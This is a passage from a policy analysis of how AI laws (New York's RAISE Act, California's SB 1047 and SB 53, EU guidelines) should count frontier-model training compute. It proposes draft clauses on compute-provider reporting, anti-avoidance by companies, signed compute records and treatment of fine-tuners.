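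According to JD Supra, New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute used for the distillation cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys about 3.5×10^24 operations on H100 chips, a threshold high enough to exclude most small distilled models. The amended act follows California's definition instead.

The six-month limit on a developer's own open weights seems unnecessary. Casper and colleagues exempt other people's open models partly because nobody can reliably find out how much compute went into them. A developer knows how much went into its own models, so it can count that compute however old the models are, as the first draft clause requires.

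Separate thresholds for cost and compute would catch projects that are large on only one measure. For example, a developer could spend heavily on data written by people, which uses no computation, or generate data cheaply with a model, which uses a lot. A developer that buys answers from another company's model knows what it paid but may not know how much computation the answers took.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered only models whose training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a model that cost less would have been exempt however much compute it used. Under the principles, exceeding either threshold would be enough. The bill's method of measuring cost is still worth keeping. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, developers would have valued training at the average market price of cloud computing when it began, so the same training run would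 have had the same cost on owned or leased chips.

Neither set of rules is neutral. Schreier worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and funded the other two researchers. The only other public guidance the three knew of came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and left out discarded versions and repeated calculations. The European list falls between the two. A legislature could adopt it with two changes that exempt safety-only training up to a cap and count teacher models that the developer or its affiliates trained but never released. Released teacher models matter less because their developers already have duties for them.

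### Reports from compute providers

A developer's own figures need something to check them against:

> A compute provider must report every customer that uses more than 10^25 operations in any 12 months across all its contracts. A company that trains models in its own data centres must report its own use in the same way.

In the example, a reporting limit equal to the legal threshold would produce no reports. With the lower limit, the regulator would receive all three figures. It could see that they add up to 1.5×10^26 if it knew that the parent and subsidiary were connected.

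Egan recommends monitoring computing below the threshold, which could reveal compute structuring and foreign customers who move small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. An early version of SB 1047 had a weaker rule that would have required operators of large clusters to have written procedures for customers who used a lot of computing, according to the California Legislature.

A customer's total includes work other than training, so these reports can show only that a developer's declared figure is implausibly low. There would also be many of them, because about 800 H100 chips running all year at 40% utilisation perform 10^25 operations. A higher reporting limit would reduce the number of reports but let a developer with several providers stay below the limit at each provider.

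### Arrangements whose main purpose is avoidance

No list of clauses will cover every arrangement. Suppose two unrelated companies agree informally that one will sell a model to the other at 9×10^25 operations and buy it back after more training. Neither owns the other, and no contract describes a joint project. A seventh clause could deal with such cases:

> Nobody may divide, transfer or relabel work on a model mainly to keep the model's reported compute total below the threshold. The regulator must count such work in full. Using less compute to stay below the threshold is not avoidance.

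The last sentence protects a developer that actually trains a smaller model to stay under a threshold, which is lawful and often welcome.

The objection is that purpose is hard to prove, as it is for the offence of structuring. Regulators could look for the signs seen in Repo 105, such as a premium paid for no commercial benefit or an agreement to reverse the deal soon afterwards. The main consequence should be that the work counts toward the threshold, and only companies that acted knowingly should be fined. In the 1.5×10^26 example, regulators don't need to prove purpose because the earlier clauses already count all the compute.

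### A signed record

The last clause requires evidence:

> Once a developer expects a model to exceed 5×10^25 operations, it must keep an itemised record of the work and of any agreement to guarantee, return or buy back the model. A senior officer must sign the record, and the regulator or an independent auditor may inspect it.

For the group in the example, the record might begin like this:

| Stage | Company | Chips | Operations (10^25) | Running total (10^25) |
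|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Parent | Owned | 6 | 6 |
| Further pre-training | Parent | Leased | 5 | 11 |
| Reinforcement learning | Subsidiary | Owned | 4 | 15 |

Each line would also give dates, chip-hours and the estimation method. The duty starts at half the threshold because a developer that thinks it is just below 10^26 most needs its arithmetic checked. The record must include side agreements because Olympus's auditor saw correct bank balances but not the pledges attached to them.

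Requiring an officer to sign for the compute figure makes one person answerable for it. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an April draft of the vetoed bill, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. The laws now in force require less. New York will forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but a wrong compute figure may not count as a statement about risk. California's civil penalty for large developers is at most $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53. That is less than 1% of the cost of 10^26 operations at $2 per chip-hour.

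Audits add expense, and auditors can miss things or be too close to their clients. The House bill would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and would bar any financial interest between the two. However, the audit would check compliance with the developer's safety framework rather than its compute figures. Developers may soon need auditors anyway. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Asking the same auditors to check the compute record would cost less than setting up a separate system.

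### What is already law

The table sets what the laws of the EU, California and, from 2027, New York require against what the draft clauses would add.

| Clause | Existing position | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Count by model and reused weights | The EU guidelines do this; California and New York add later modifications to the original run | An express US rule on reused weights, and no double counting |
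| Attribute leased compute to whoever directs the training | All three count the computation, whoever owns the chips | A named person who must report it |
| Add affiliates and contractors | The EU counts work "on behalf of" the provider; the two states add affiliates' revenue only | Affiliates' work on the model |
| Define control | The two states refer to control without defining it | A test of shares, decisions and risk |
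| Keep a running sum | The EU guidelines do this for the provider's own model | No reset on a sale |
| Reports from compute providers | None for a model's total | Reports from 10^25 operations a year |
| Forbid avoidance | No express rule in the compute definitions | A purpose test |
| Signed record | The EU expects providers to document their estimates; California requires no compute figure | An itemised, signed record from half the threshold |

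The EU guidelines are not binding, so a court could still overturn the parts marked as existing there. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress could settle several of these points nationally. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act. The July text of that bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending, but its definition of a frontier developer, like California's, doesn't expressly count their compute. After a review at least every two years, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and developers would get at least 180 days' notice of a new threshold. Casper and colleagues suggest quarterly or half-yearly reviews, which would keep the thresholds more current but give developers less certainty.

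### Independent fine-tuners and joint research

Counting compute by model could burden people who did little of the training. If a university lab adds 10^22 operations to an open model that took 1.5×10^26, the resulting model is over the threshold. The lab should not have a leading developer's duties because of such a small addition.

Europe uses the one-third test, which for this model means 5×10^25 operations. SB 1047 used a fixed limit instead. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the final bill treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A fixed limit is easier to apply because a company always knows how much compute it added but may not know how much was used to train the original model.

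Casper and colleagues would go further and ignore the original training whenever the weights are free and open. That is too generous to large companies, since one that added 9×10^25 operations to somebody else's 9×10^25 would report only half of the finished model's compute. A better test would give an independent company duties if the finished model exceeds 10^26 operations and the company added at least 3×10^25 of them. This would still miss some models, such as those to which several unconnected companies each add a little compute, but that seems acceptable if it leaves thousands of small projects alone.

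Joint research could also make each partner liable for figures it cannot check. To avoid this, one coordinator could file the record, which is the usual arrangement under the European guidelines, and each partner would be responsible only for its own entries. Casper and colleagues concede that projects with many loosely connected contributors need more detailed standards.

Morrison Foerster notes that New York's exemption for academic research also covers the Empire AI Consortium. Such an exemption should relieve the university of its duties, but if a company releases a model that a university partly trained, the company should still count the computation the university used.

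### Trade secrets, competition law and providers abroad

Competitors can infer some of a developer's methods from its compute figure. If a competitor learns that pre-training took 1.5×10^26 operations and guesses that the model has 500 billion parameters, the 6 · P · D formula gives about 50 trillion training tokens. Competitors could learn more from an itemised record, including how the developer divides its compute between training stages.

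The record should therefore go to the regulator in confidence. The European Commission already promises to respect business secrecy when it reviews a provider's arguments, and the House bill calls for assessment reports to be submitted securely and trade secrets to be protected. The public could still learn whether a model is above the threshold, but outside researchers could not check the arithmetic as analysts might have done with Repo 105.

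Competition law is a concern mainly if compute providers exchange customer data with each other, because they could use it to divide up customers or coordinate prices. Reporting to a regulator avoids most of this risk, because the regulator adds up the figures and no provider sees another's. Seferis and Fist suggest identifying customers by code instead of by name, which also limits the damage if the data leak.

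Compute providers abroad are the hardest for a regulator to reach. If the leased 5×10^25 FLOP in the example ran in a country with no reporting duty, the regulator would receive no report from the provider. The parent would still have to list the work in its record, and the regulator could require the parent to make usage logs a condition of every lease. The payments would also appear in the parent's books. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle to pooling providers' data is getting countries to agree, although they think some companies might share it voluntarily first.

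Regulators can more easily reach foreign developers that want to sell in their market. The EU requires a provider based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the Union before it places a model on the market, unless the model is open-source and below the systemic-risk class. Officials can then ask the representative for the record. This does not help with a developer that trains and rents compute abroad and keeps the model for its own use.
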